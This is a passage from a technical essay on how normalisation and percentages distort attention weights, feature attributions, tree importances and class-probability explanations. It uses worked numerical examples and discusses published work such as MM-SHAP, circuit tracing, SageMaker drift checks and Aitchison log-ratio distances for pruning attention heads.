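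Some experiments do find large losses in accuracy. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) tests an unusual architecture in which a softmax gate divides a budget among relevant tokens and filler. With 128 tokens, the relevant ones got 99.2% of the budget and accuracy was 98.3%. With 8,192 tokens, the figures were 67.3% and 84.0%, and with 262,144 they were 6.6% and 3.5%. But in the same paper, a variant that passes information through 16 fixed slots lost much less accuracy, falling from 87.2% to 76.3%, even though its relevant share fell further, from 96.2% to 1.4%.

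*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that dilution is why ordinary language models can fail to find the right document as the number of documents grows. As remedies, it considers making the softmax depend on input length and shortlisting documents so that fewer tokens enter the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces the softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If the relevant tokens score far enough above the irrelevant ones, adding more irrelevant tokens then doesn't reduce the relevant tokens' weights.

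*The First Drop of Ink* found that a temperature of 0.9 consistently made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate, although a lower temperature should also have helped if the only problem were too little weight on the right passage. One possible reason is that a lower temperature favours whichever tokens already have the highest scores, including those of a misleading passage. It also changes every head, although earlier work that the study relies on found that only about 1–2% of heads retrieve the relevant information.

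Removing tokens is a more direct remedy for dilution, but it is hard to interpret as a test of whether dilution matters. In *ToDoPro*, Sun, Sun and Yiu (2026) discard uninformative tokens from the reference images given to an image generator, and report better pictures and faster generation. They expect this to reduce both dilution and interference from irrelevant tokens that attract unusual amounts of attention. Deleting a token removes both its term in the softmax denominator and its value vector's contribution, so better pictures do not show which removal helped.

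The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes Take-along Visual Conditioning, a method for reasoning models that carries image information into later stages of the reasoning and compresses the redundant parts. This makes the image more available late in a response, but also changes where the image information appears and how many tokens it occupies.

A narrower test would keep all the tokens and add the same constant to every image token's score as the text grows. In the example, the text becomes 15 times as long, so adding ln 15, or 2.71, would raise the image's share from 25% back to 83% without changing the ratios among the image tokens. If this made answers after long reasoning more accurate, dilution would be a likely cause of the errors. Accuracy might not improve, since it stayed flat when Zhang and colleagues raised attention on the relevant object in Qwen3-VL-8B.

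## Attribution scores rescaled to percentages or measured in class probability

A transformer's attention weights add up to one by design. Attributions usually have no fixed total, so one feature's attribution can grow without lowering the others. This changes if an analyst converts the attributions to percentages or explains the probability of a class, which can rise only if the probability of another class falls.

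### Dividing by a sum that varies

Suppose a model's average prediction is 1.0, and it predicts 1.8 for one customer and 3.0 for another. With the average as the base value, completeness requires the Shapley values to sum to 0.8 for the first customer and 2.0 for the second.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 0.4 (50%) | 0.3 (37.5%) | 0.1 (12.5%) | 0.8 |
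| Second customer | 1.6 (80%) | 0.3 (15%) | 0.1 (5%) | 2.0 |

Features B and C add the same amounts to both predictions. Their percentages are lower for the second customer only because A's larger contribution makes the sum 2.5 times as large. Anyone who also knows the prediction and the base value can convert the percentages back to the original scores, since 15% of 2.0 is 0.3.

Negative attributions cause a different problem. Values of 1.0, −0.9 and 0.1 sum to 0.2, so dividing by the sum gives 500%, −450% and 50%. These percentages add up to 100%, but they aren't a composition, because a composition has only positive parts. The next table shows what happens as B's attribution becomes slightly more negative.

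| Attributions of A, B and C | Sum | Divided by the sum | Signs dropped first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, −0.9, 0.1 | 0.2 | 500%, −450%, 50% | 50%, 45%, 5% |
| 1.0, −1.0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1000%, −1000%, 100% | 48%, 48%, 5% |
| 1.0, −1.1, 0.1 | 0 | Undefined | 45%, 50%, 5% |
| 1.0, −1.2, 0.1 | −0.1 | −1000%, 1200%, −100% | 43%, 52%, 4% |

A sum near zero makes the percentages very large, and a negative sum reverses their signs. In the last row, A raises the prediction but gets −1000%. If the base value is the average prediction, such large percentages are most likely in unremarkable cases, because their predictions are close to the average and their attributions nearly cancel out.

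Dropping the signs first makes the percentages stable, but they no longer show which features raise the prediction and which lower it. Attributions of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 would also give 50%, 45% and 5%, although the prediction would then be 2.0 above the base value instead of 0.2. The percentages are also harder to convert back to attributions. In the first row, multiplying A's 50% by the difference between the prediction and the base value gives 0.1 instead of A's attribution of 1.0.

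The percentages also depend on whether the analyst combines features before or after dropping the signs. If A and B were two measures of income, adding their signed contributions first would give 0.1, the same as C's, and income would get 50%. Dropping the signs first would give income 95%.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers. All ten ranked features somewhere in their work by mean absolute attribution across a data set. Some pointed out that this average hides features that are rare but have a large influence when present.

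A rare feature can also change the other features' percentages when it becomes more common. Suppose two hospitals use the same medical model with the same base value, and the model adds 5 to the prediction for patients with a rare condition. Two other features contribute 0.40 and 0.05 for every patient. In the first hospital, 1% of patients have the condition, so its mean contribution is 0.05 and the percentages are 10% for the condition and 80% and 10% for the other two features. In the second, 10% of patients have it, so its mean contribution is 0.50 and the percentages are 53%, 42% and 5%. The other two features' raw means are still 0.40 and 0.05.

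### Importances from decision trees

A decision tree repeatedly splits the training data into groups with less mixed outcomes. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction in mixing from its splits, with more weight given to splits that affect more data points. The Python library scikit-learn normalises these importances to sum to one.

Rescaling to percentages discards the total reduction, which measures how much the tree learned from its training data. A tree that hardly separates the outcomes can give income the same 60% as a tree that separates them almost perfectly. Comparing income's importance between two models is therefore unsafe without their totals. If a team adds a feature and income's share drops from 40% to 20%, the new feature may have doubled the total or replaced income in some splits.

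Users have noticed that the importances do not always sum to one. Huang (2016), in *The sum of feature importances !=1*, asks why this happens in gradient boosting, a method that builds many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Huang suspects the cause is trees with only a root and no splits. In the scikit-learn mailing list's *Gradient Boosting* (2016) thread, a user reports that the sum fell below 1 once a model had 712 trees. Both reports fit a procedure that normalises each tree's importances and then averages over all the trees. Under that procedure, the sum for 90 ordinary trees and 10 root-only trees would be 0.9.

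Normalising one tree's importances preserves the order of its features, but normalising several trees with different totals before averaging them can also change the overall ranking. Suppose one tree has raw importances of 0.30 for income and 0.20 for age, and another has 0.01 for income and 0.04 for age. Adding the raw amounts gives 0.31 for income and 0.24 for age, so income ranks first with 56% of the total. Normalising each tree first gives income 60% in one and 20% in the other, which average to 40%, so age ranks first. This happens because the second tree counts as much as the first, even though it hardly improved the predictions.

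### Text and image shares

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use percentages to measure how much vision-language models rely on text and on images. They estimate a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, then sum the absolute values separately for the text and the image. The text share is the text's sum divided by the two sums combined.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared six models on several tasks, including judging whether a caption matches an image. LXMERT had an average text share of 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for captions taken from other images. They describe this as a move to a higher "textual degree", which is correct as a description of the proportions. The ratio of text to image contributions roughly tripled, from 0.55 to 1.69, but the shares would be the same whether the text's contributions had tripled or the image's had fallen to a third.

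They also use the measure to study fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task. A version of the ALBEF model fine-tuned to answer questions had lost the ability to judge captions. It accepted 99.9% of the matching captions and rejected none of the mismatched ones, yet its text shares were 64.1% and 62.8%. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that they can calculate the measure for a model that fails the task. However, if the model's output hardly depends on its input, all the raw contributions may be close to zero. A text share of 64% would then be weak evidence that the model uses text.

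Stable shares are ambiguous for the same reason. When the researchers tested LXMERT on a harder set of counting questions, the rate at which it scored the correct caption above the wrong one fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. They take this as evidence that the measure does not depend on accuracy. Text and image contributions must have changed by about the same factor, but the share does not show whether, for example, both stayed the same or both halved. Publishing the two sums alongside the share would show which happened.

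Estimating the Shapley values adds a separate error. For an input with p tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank sample only 2p + 1 combinations of tokens, and they say that the errors average out over a data set. Errors in signed values can average out, but taking absolute values makes every error positive for a token whose true value is zero. Because the study uses similar numbers of text tokens and image patches, these errors would probably move the text share towards 50%.

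### Edges in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw graphs of how a language model arrives at its next token. They replace part of the model with an approximation made of features that are easier to interpret. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, candidate next tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the approximation misses. Each edge's weight is one node's contribution to another. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to the input to its activation function, much as completeness makes attributions add up to a difference in output.

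These raw weights have no fixed total. To find the most influential nodes, the method takes the absolute value of each edge's weight and divides it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same target. It then multiplies these shares along each path from a node to the candidate tokens and adds up the results. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence.

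Incoming edges of 1.0, −0.9 and 0.1 therefore become 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero, which would give 0.91, 0 and 0.09. The second node would then have no influence, although taking absolute values makes it almost as influential as the first.

Influence scores cannot safely be compared between prompts. If an edge has a raw weight of 1.0 in two prompts, but the absolute values of the edges into its target sum to 2 in the first and 10 in the second, its share falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The pruning step may then remove the edge's source from the second graph. A reader comparing the pruned graphs might conclude that the model used the feature for only one prompt, even though it contributed the same amount to the target in both. A node's absence can also depend on the pruning threshold. In one of the paper's examples, lowering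 the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55.

Comparing two approximations of the same model has a similar problem. The fixed sum includes error nodes as well as features, so a better approximation with smaller errors can raise a feature's share even if the feature's raw edges stay the same.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by switching features off. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of switching it off better than its direct edges or its activation did. These results support ranking the nodes within a graph, but they don't show that a score of 0.10 in one graph means a smaller effect than 0.50 in another.

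The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they do not show how a feature affects the answer by changing attention scores.

In May 2025, Anthropic published software that makes these graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Anyone using it to compare prompts can look at the edge weights before normalisation. A change in those weights still needs interpretation, but it can't be caused by the size of the other edges into the same target.

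### Alerts when attributions drift

Companies also compare attributions over time to check whether a deployed model still relies on the same features. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) describe Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor, a service that checks for such "feature attribution drift" along with changes in data and bias. A dashboard that showed SHAP values as percentages could easily mislead. If the first customer in the earlier table were typical of January and the second of February, B and C would seem to have lost more than half their importance.

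Amazon's own check avoids this by ranking the features. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains its score, NDCG. The calculation ranks the features by their attributions on live data, divides each feature's training attribution by log₂(rank + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the same total for the training order. Identical orders give a score of 1, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert.

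Suppose the training attributions of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Live attributions of A, B and C | Live order | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 0.3, 0.1 | A, B, C | 1.00 | No |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | B, A, C | 0.94 | No |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 | B, C, A | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.45 | B, C, A | 0.88 | Yes |

Converting each list to percentages would not change any of these scores. But the check misses a feature whose attribution quadruples without changing its rank, as in the first row. The last two rows have the same score, although A's attribution halved in one and stayed the same in the other. An alert therefore shows that the order changed, but a feature that dropped in rank may contribute as much as before.

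According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the service calculates one score for each label the model predicts. A team that gets an alert therefore has to compare the raw attributions to see which features moved.

The score also depends on how the service summarises attributions across cases. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists the mean absolute value, the median and the mean square as options. If every feature's contribution has the same size in all cases, mean squares would change the training values to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01. The second row's score would then be 0.88 instead of 0.94, low enough to trigger an alert. The median keeps the signs, so a feature that strongly raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can have a median near zero.

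### How other classes enter a probability

An attribution can depend on a fixed total even if nobody converts it to a percentage. This happens when the output being explained is a class probability, because class probabilities sum to 1 and each depends on the logit of every class. As with attention weights, the probability p_c of class c changes at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c) with respect to its own logit and −p_c p_k with respect to the logit of another class k.

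Suppose a feature changes each logit zₖ at a rate of rₖ. Adding up its effects through all the logits gives:

rate of change of p_c = p_c (r_c − Σₖ pₖrₖ)

So a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit faster than it raises the probability-weighted average of all the logits. If it raises only the logit of another class, r_c is zero and the result is negative.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the class probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a single feature raises the second logit to 2, they become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The feature's effect on the first class is then zero when measured in logits and −0.20 in probability.

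*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on image classifiers, recommended using logits for a related task. Simonyan and colleagues generated images to show what a network had learned about a class, by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the class's logit. They didn't use the probability because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the first class's probability reaches 0.90 if its logit rises by 1.51, but also if the other two each fall by 1.51. An image produced in the second way might show the absence of other objects more than the presence of the right one. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were "not visually prominent".

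The same paper introduced saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to changes in it, and used the logit for those too. Using the logit did not become a universal convention. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, a 2021 survey, describes the class scores to be explained as usually normalised to sum to 1.

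Measuring attribution in class probability instead of logits can reverse a ranking of features. For example, if the logits for three classes are 2, 2 and 0, one feature might raise the first logit by 0.5 while another lowers the second logit by 2. Only the first feature affects the first class's logit, but the second feature would raise that class's probability more, by 0.32 compared with 0.12.

Probabilities also respond less to changes in the logits when the model is confident. At logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first probability rises at a rate of 0.22 per unit of its own logit. At 10, 1 and 0, the rate is only 0.00017. A feature could therefore seem to lose nearly all its influence on a confident prediction even if its effect on the logits stayed the same. Measuring attribution on a logit doesn't avoid every such problem, because responses can also flatten out inside the network. In *EAP-GP*,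 Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) find that gradient-based methods for identifying circuits (the parts of a model that perform a particular task) suffer from zero gradients or attribution scores that stop responding to changes in the input.

These effects also change percentage shares. Suppose a model with two outcomes starts at a probability of 0.5, and two features add 4 and 1 to the log-odds, which is the difference between the two logits. Their Shapley shares are 80% and 20% in log-odds. In probability, their Shapley values are 0.37 and 0.12, which gives shares of 75% and 25%. In *MM-SHAP*, CLIP outputs a score that isn't limited to between 0 and 1, while LXMERT and ALBEF output probabilities, so some of the difference between CLIP's text share and theirs may come from the scale.

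### Comparing a class with a rival

A logit has its own weakness, because its absolute level is arbitrary. If a feature raises every logit by 1, its attribution is 1 for every class, yet all the probabilities stay the same. The usual solution is to subtract the logit of a rival class. Since the logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a number that all classes share, that number cancels:

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁/p₂)

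The logit difference is therefore the log of the ratio between two classes' probabilities, with the second class as the reference. The table compares it with the other measures for several changes in the logits.

| Logits | First logit | First probability | First minus second | First minus third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Second rises: (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.47 | 0 | 2 |
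| First and second rise: (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 0.71 | 1 | 3 |
| All rise: (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

When only the second logit rises, the first class loses its whole lead over the second class but keeps its full lead over the third. Whether the model has shifted away from the first class therefore depends on which class the first is compared with.

Researchers often use the logit difference in activation patching, which tests what a part of a model does. They run the model on two prompts, copy the part's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", they might measure the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". The second prompt could swap the names so that "John" becomes the right answer.

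With this choice of rival, the test measures what makes the model favour one name over the other, but it misses anything that raises both names equally. Suppose the first two logits in the table belong to "Mary" and "John", and the third to "the". A component that makes any name more likely could change the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0). The difference between the names would stay at 1, so the component would get no credit, even though it raised "Mary" from 2 to 3 relative to "the". A researcher who wants to know why the model writes a name at all needs a rival that isn't a name, such as "the".

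### Explaining all the classes at once

An analyst can also explain the whole list of class probabilities instead of choosing a rival class. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature a contribution that is a list of positive numbers, one per class, summing to one. To apply a contribution, we multiply each class's probability by the matching number and rescale the results to sum to one.

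In the running example, the feature that raises the second logit by 1 has the contribution (0.21, 0.58, 0.21). The first and third numbers are equal because the feature does not favour either of those classes over the other. A feature with no effect would have three equal numbers. Multiplying the contribution by the original probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and rescaling gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

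As with ordinary Shapley values, the method averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features, but it averages the logarithms of ratios. Noé and colleagues prove that the result is the only one with three properties:

- Efficiency: applying all the contributions to the base distribution gives the model's prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect get the same contribution.
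- Linearity: if a model combines two others by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling, its contributions combine in the same way.

Their main example is a classifier that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. They measure the strength of each contribution by its distance from a list of equal numbers. For a *versicolor* flower, petal width has a strength of 1.27, petal length 1.02, sepal width 0.36 and sepal length 0.28. These strengths have no fixed total, so one can grow without lowering the others. Petal length and petal width push the prediction in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

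Petal length has a component of only about 0.01 in the direction of another species, *virginica*. A component of zero keeps a class constant relative to the geometric mean of the classes, but the class's probability can still change. The small component therefore doesn't support Noé and colleagues' conclusion that petal length has little influence on the probability of *virginica*. For example, a contribution proportional to (2.72, 1, 0.37) has no component in the direction of the second class. Applied to three equal probabilities, it gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the second class falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The zero component means that the feature favours neither the second class nor the other classes as a group, but the second class's probability still falls because the first class's probability rises.

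It is more common to calculate ordinary Shapley values for each class separately. Noé and colleagues object that this makes it hard to see a feature's effect on the whole distribution, and that adding the contributions one at a time can give intermediate results that aren't valid probability distributions. For instance, a class could have a base probability of 0.2, contributions of −0.3 and +0.5, and a final probability of 0.4. Adding the negative contribution first gives −0.1. This is awkward for a chart that adds the contributions in sequence, but it doesn't make them wrong as averages.

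Explaining the whole distribution is harder with many classes. A two-dimensional chart can show three classes, and a three-dimensional one can show four. For ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues compare selected digits, such as 0 against 6, or 1 against 7 and 8 together, which again requires choosing a reference. A language model has a class for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. The estimation method also assumes that the features are independent, and it needs more computation as their number grows. The researchers describe their experiments as proofs of concept, so the theory is much better established than the method's practical usefulness.

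### When the probability itself is the question

In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) argues for explaining probabilities directly, because people usually care about a token's probability, and contributions to a logit don't add up to it. The method measures how a token's probability arises across the layers of a language model. It applies the model's final normalisation and softmax to the internal state after each chosen layer, skipping the later layers. A layer's contribution is the resulting probability minus the probability at the previous chosen layer.

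If the probabilities after three layers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0, the contributions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. They add up to 0.9 because each intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once. Nguyen starts from Integrated Gradients, but the default version of the method needs no gradients because it reduces to these subtractions.

Nguyen tests the arithmetic on Llama-3.2-1B's answer to a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the word "capital", 0.96 of the probability is already present at layer 12. The model writes "Hanoi" as two tokens, "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", only 0.03 is present at layer 12, and the last layer adds 0.59. Some contributions are negative, such as −0.08 for "capital" at layer 14.

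A negative contribution may mean that the layer lowered the token's logit or that it raised the logits of other tokens. Equal changes in a logit can also produce unequal contributions. If one layer changes the logits from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) and the next changes them to (4, 0, 0), the first class's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.79 and then to 0.96. The first layer's contribution is 0.45 and the second's is 0.18, although each added 2 to the logit. Changes in probability are a sensible way to identify when the prediction became readable, but a poor measure of how much evidence each layer added.

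The method also omits a layer's effect on the output through later layers, a limitation Nguyen accepts in order to get an exact sum. The contributions depend on which layers the user includes. In the example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, leaving out the second layer would raise the third layer's contribution from 0.3 to 0.8.

The subtractions add up exactly for any sequence of numbers, so the exact total is not evidence that the layers the method picks out matter to the model. Nguyen proposes to test whether they do by disabling layers and checking whether the token's probability falls most at the layer to which the method attributes it, but has not yet reported the results.

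For some purposes, a probability is the right thing to explain. If a bank refuses loans when the predicted probability of default is above 20%, an applicant wants to know what pushed the probability over that limit. If the model predicts three outcomes (repayment on time, late repayment and default), a feature that lowers only the logit for repayment on time also raises the probability of default. An explanation that omitted this feature because the default logit stayed the same would hide part of the reason for the refusal.

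## Log-ratio corrections and the choice of reference part

Aitchison's correction is to analyse the logarithms of ratios instead of the shares. It doesn't specify which ratios to form, and a part that seems to fall under one choice can stay constant under another.

### Three log-ratios applied to one change

Take the raw amounts of 10, 6 and 4 for A, B and C again, and let A triple to 30.

An additive log-ratio is the logarithm of a part divided by a chosen reference part. With C as the reference, B's log-ratio is ln(6/4), or 0.41, both before and after the change, and A's rises by ln 3, or 1.10. With A as the reference, the log-ratios of B and C both fall by 1.10, as if each had shrunk to a third. (The difference between two logits is also an additive log-ratio, with the rival class as the reference.)

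A centred log-ratio divides each part by the geometric mean of all the parts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a reference part. Here the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three amounts, rises from 6.21 to 8.96 because it includes A. This lowers the centred log-ratios of B and C by (ln 3)/3, or 0.37.

| Log-ratio | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
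| Additive, reference C | +1.10 | 0 | Reference |
| Additive, reference B | +1.10 | Reference | 0 |
| Additive, reference A | Reference | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Centred | +0.73 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

The centred log-ratios in a list always sum to zero, so a rise in one still has to lower others. If only one of n parts changes, growing by a factor g, the centred log-ratios of the others fall by (ln g)/n, which is small in a long list. Suppose one of 100 tokens has half the weight in an attention row and its exponential triples. All the other weights halve, but their centred log-ratios fall by only 0.011. If the exponentials of 50 of the 100 tokens tripled, the centred log-ratios of the other 50 would fall by 0.55. The fall would be just as large in a longer list if half the exponentials tripled.

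A balance compares two groups of parts by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their geometric means and multiplying it by √(rs/(r + s)), where r and s are the numbers of parts in the two groups. In the example, the balance of A against B and C together rises from 0.58 to 1.48, and the balance of B against C stays at 0.29. If an analyst had grouped A with B instead, the balance of that group against C would have risen from 0.54 to 0.99, and the analyst might have wrongly concluded that B had gained on C.

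All these results are correct, and they would be the same if A had stayed at 10 while B and C fell to a third of their original values. A log-ratio makes the comparison explicit, but it can't show which part changed. Someone who uses C as the reference and reports that A tripled is assuming that C stayed the same.

### Centred attention scores

*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* proves that the centred log-ratio of a token's attention weight equals the token's attention score minus the mean score of its row. For example, scores of 2.30, 1.79 and 1.39 have a mean of 1.83, so the centred scores are 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. The corresponding weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and their centred log-ratios are the same three numbers.

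The log of an attention weight equals the token's score minus the log of the sum of exponentiated scores in its row. That second term is the same for every token in the row, so subtracting the row's mean log weight cancels it. A researcher who has saved only the attention weights can therefore still recover every difference between scores within a row.

On a passage of Dickens, the first token had an average centred score of about 6.1 in one head of Llama-3.2-1B, and the token at the query's own position had an average of 1.5. The first token's weight was therefore typically about 450 times the geometric mean of its row and about 100 times the weight at the query's own position.

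These numbers depend on which tokens enter the mean. A query in a language model can attend only to its own token and earlier ones, so the mean covers more tokens at later positions. The same paper uses a second version that averages over every position in the text, including the later ones that the model masks out. Within a row, the two versions differ by a constant, so they agree on every comparison between tokens, but they can disagree on comparisons between rows.

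Even with only the visible tokens, a centred score can change a lot while the weight barely changes. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a weight of 0.665 and a centred score of 1. Adding a token with a score of −5 hardly affects the weight, but it lowers the mean from 1 to −0.5, so the centred score rises to 2.5. A researcher following one token through a growing text would do better to compare it with a fixed token or a fixed group of tokens.

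### Splitting a distance into a sink term and a content term

Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the squared Aitchison distance, which adds up the squared differences between two rows' centred log-ratios, splits exactly into two terms:

distance² = (content distance)² + (difference in sink balance)²

The content distance is the Aitchison distance after dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights. The sink balance is the balance of the sink against all the content tokens. Of the three heads compared earlier, with weights p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and r = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), p and q differ only in sink balance, while p and r differ only in how they divide weight among the content tokens.

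| Heads | Difference in sink balance | Content distance | Full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| p and r | 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

Head q is closer to p than head r is by both the full distance and the content distance. The two distances can give different orderings because the full distance includes the sink. If the sinks in p and r grew beyond about 0.96 and everything else stayed in proportion, r would be closer to p by the full distance.

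The content distance excludes the sink by definition, so it does not change with the sink's weight. This is why dropping the sink reversed none of the comparisons that used this distance in the tests on ten models. Jensen-Shannon divergence would also show no reversals if the analyst always dropped the sink first, so the result is a reason to state how one treats the sink rather than a reason to use logarithms.

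The sink term also depends on how the remaining weight is split among the content tokens. Suppose two rows both give 0.80 to the sink, and one splits the rest into 0.10 and 0.10 while the other splits it into 0.199 and 0.001. The sink balance is 1.70 in the first row and 3.30 in the second, because the tiny weight pulls down the geometric mean of the content tokens. This difference does not mean that the sink takes more attention in the second row, since its weight and its log-odds, ln(0.80/0.20), are the same in both.

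### Changes in the scores that the distance ignores

Papamichalis and Ruane recommend the Aitchison distance partly because it is unchanged by a shared bias, which adds the same number to a given token's score in both rows. For example, the rows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have a Euclidean distance of 0.42 and an Aitchison distance of 1.30. If the first token's score rises by 2.30 in both, the rows become (0.91, 0.05, 0.04) and (0.71, 0.11, 0.18). Their Euclidean distance falls to 0.25, but their Aitchison distance is still 1.30.

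The second is temperature, which scales every Aitchison distance by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged, but can change the order of Jensen-Shannon divergences. To measure this effect, Papamichalis and Ruane dropped the sinks, rescaled the content tokens' scores by factors between 0.5 and 2, and listed the 20% of heads with the closest neighbours. In Pythia-160M, up to 38% of the heads on the Jensen-Shannon list changed. The effect was smaller in the models with the largest sinks, at 13% in Llama-3.2-1B and 10% in Llama-3.2-3B.

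Aitchison distances are guaranteed to keep their order only if every head has the same change in temperature. The cosine similarity between two lists of centred log-ratios stays the same even if the changes differ between heads, but a shared bias can change it.

A theorem in the same paper picks out the Aitchison distance, up to a constant factor, as the only one with five properties:

- It is a metric, so it is symmetric, is zero only for identical rows, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route.
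- Shared biases do not change it.
- It scales with temperature as described above.
- It treats all tokens alike.
- It obeys the parallelogram law, a rule about sums and differences that Euclidean distances satisfy.

Adding up the absolute differences between centred log-ratios, instead of squaring them, would give a distance with every property except the last.

The theorem doesn't show that an analyst should want these properties. A head's output generally changes with its temperature and with a bias on one token, although Papamichalis and Ruane describe these invariances as the transformer's own. The change that always leaves the output the same is adding one constant to every score in a row, and that already has no effect on any measure calculated from the weights. Treating all tokens alike is also a choice, since it counts a token with a weight of 0.0001 as much as one with 0.5.

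### Pruning heads that look redundant

If a distance between attention rows measures something useful, it should help identify heads a model can do without. Papamichalis and Ruane tested this by calling a head redundant when another head had a very similar average row. They switched off the most redundant 10%, 20% or 30% of heads and measured the model's perplexity on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

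In the simplest version, a head's nearest neighbour can be in any layer, and both heads of a similar pair can be removed, which leaves neither to perform their function. A second version restricts neighbours to the same layer and keeps one head of each pair. Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 15.3 before pruning. The table shows its perplexity after 20% of its heads are removed.

| Basis for choosing heads | Any layer | Same layer, one of each pair kept |
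|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, sink kept | 2,094 | 617 |
| Jensen-Shannon, sink dropped | 71 | 2,642 |
| Aitchison, sink kept | 2,480 | Not reported |
| Aitchison, sink dropped | 64 | 45 |
| Random choice, two draws | 187 and 296 | Not reported |

In the any-layer version, almost all the improvement comes from dropping the sink, which alone lowers the perplexity from 2,094 to 71. Switching to log-ratios as well lowers it to 64, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Llama-3.2-3B, Jensen-Shannon divergence without the sink does better than the content distance, at 25 compared with 40.

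In the same-layer version, log-ratios look much better (45 against 2,642) in only one of the three language models where dropping the sink helped. The two measures gave 27 and 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 23 and 24 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that the failures with the sink kept may occur because large sinks squeeze all the distances into a narrow range, where their order contains little information. That can't be the whole explanation, because a ranking with no information should do about as well as a random choice, and 2,094 is at least seven times worse. Ranking by distances with the sink kept must lead to the removal of heads that the model needs, perhaps most of a group that does the same job.

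The order also depends on how many heads are removed. With 10% removed from Llama-3.2-1B, the full Aitchison distance, which includes the sink, gave the best result, 18 compared with 46 for the content distance. With 30% removed, it gave 51,743 compared with 80 for the content distance.

Keeping the sink worked better in GPT-2 and all five Pythia models, six of the nine language models tested. The next table gives perplexities for some of the other models, again at 20% and with neighbours from any layer.

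| Model | Before pruning | Jensen-Shannon, sink kept | Jensen-Shannon, sink dropped | Aitchison, sink dropped | Random, two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 311 | 25 | 40 | 39 and 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | 112 | 28 | 30 | 30 and 35 |
| GPT-2 | 44 | 75 | 106 | 105 | 314 and 171 |
| Pythia-160M | 131 | 142 | 737 | 722 | 312 and 282 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20 | 33 | 593 | 378 | 54 and 47 |

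Random choices beat the content distance in 15 of 30 cases across ten models and three pruning levels. In ViT-B/16, the image classifier, all the criteria performed about equally well.

The choice of heads based on the content distance was also unstable. When Papamichalis and Ruane repeated the same-layer test with different samples of text, the overlap between the chosen sets was only 0.36 to 0.77, where 1 means identical sets. For Jensen-Shannon divergence with the sink, the overlap was 0.92 to 1.00 in the language models.

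Pruning is also an indirect test of a distance between attention rows, because heads with identical rows can still have different value vectors.

### Predicting when to drop the sink

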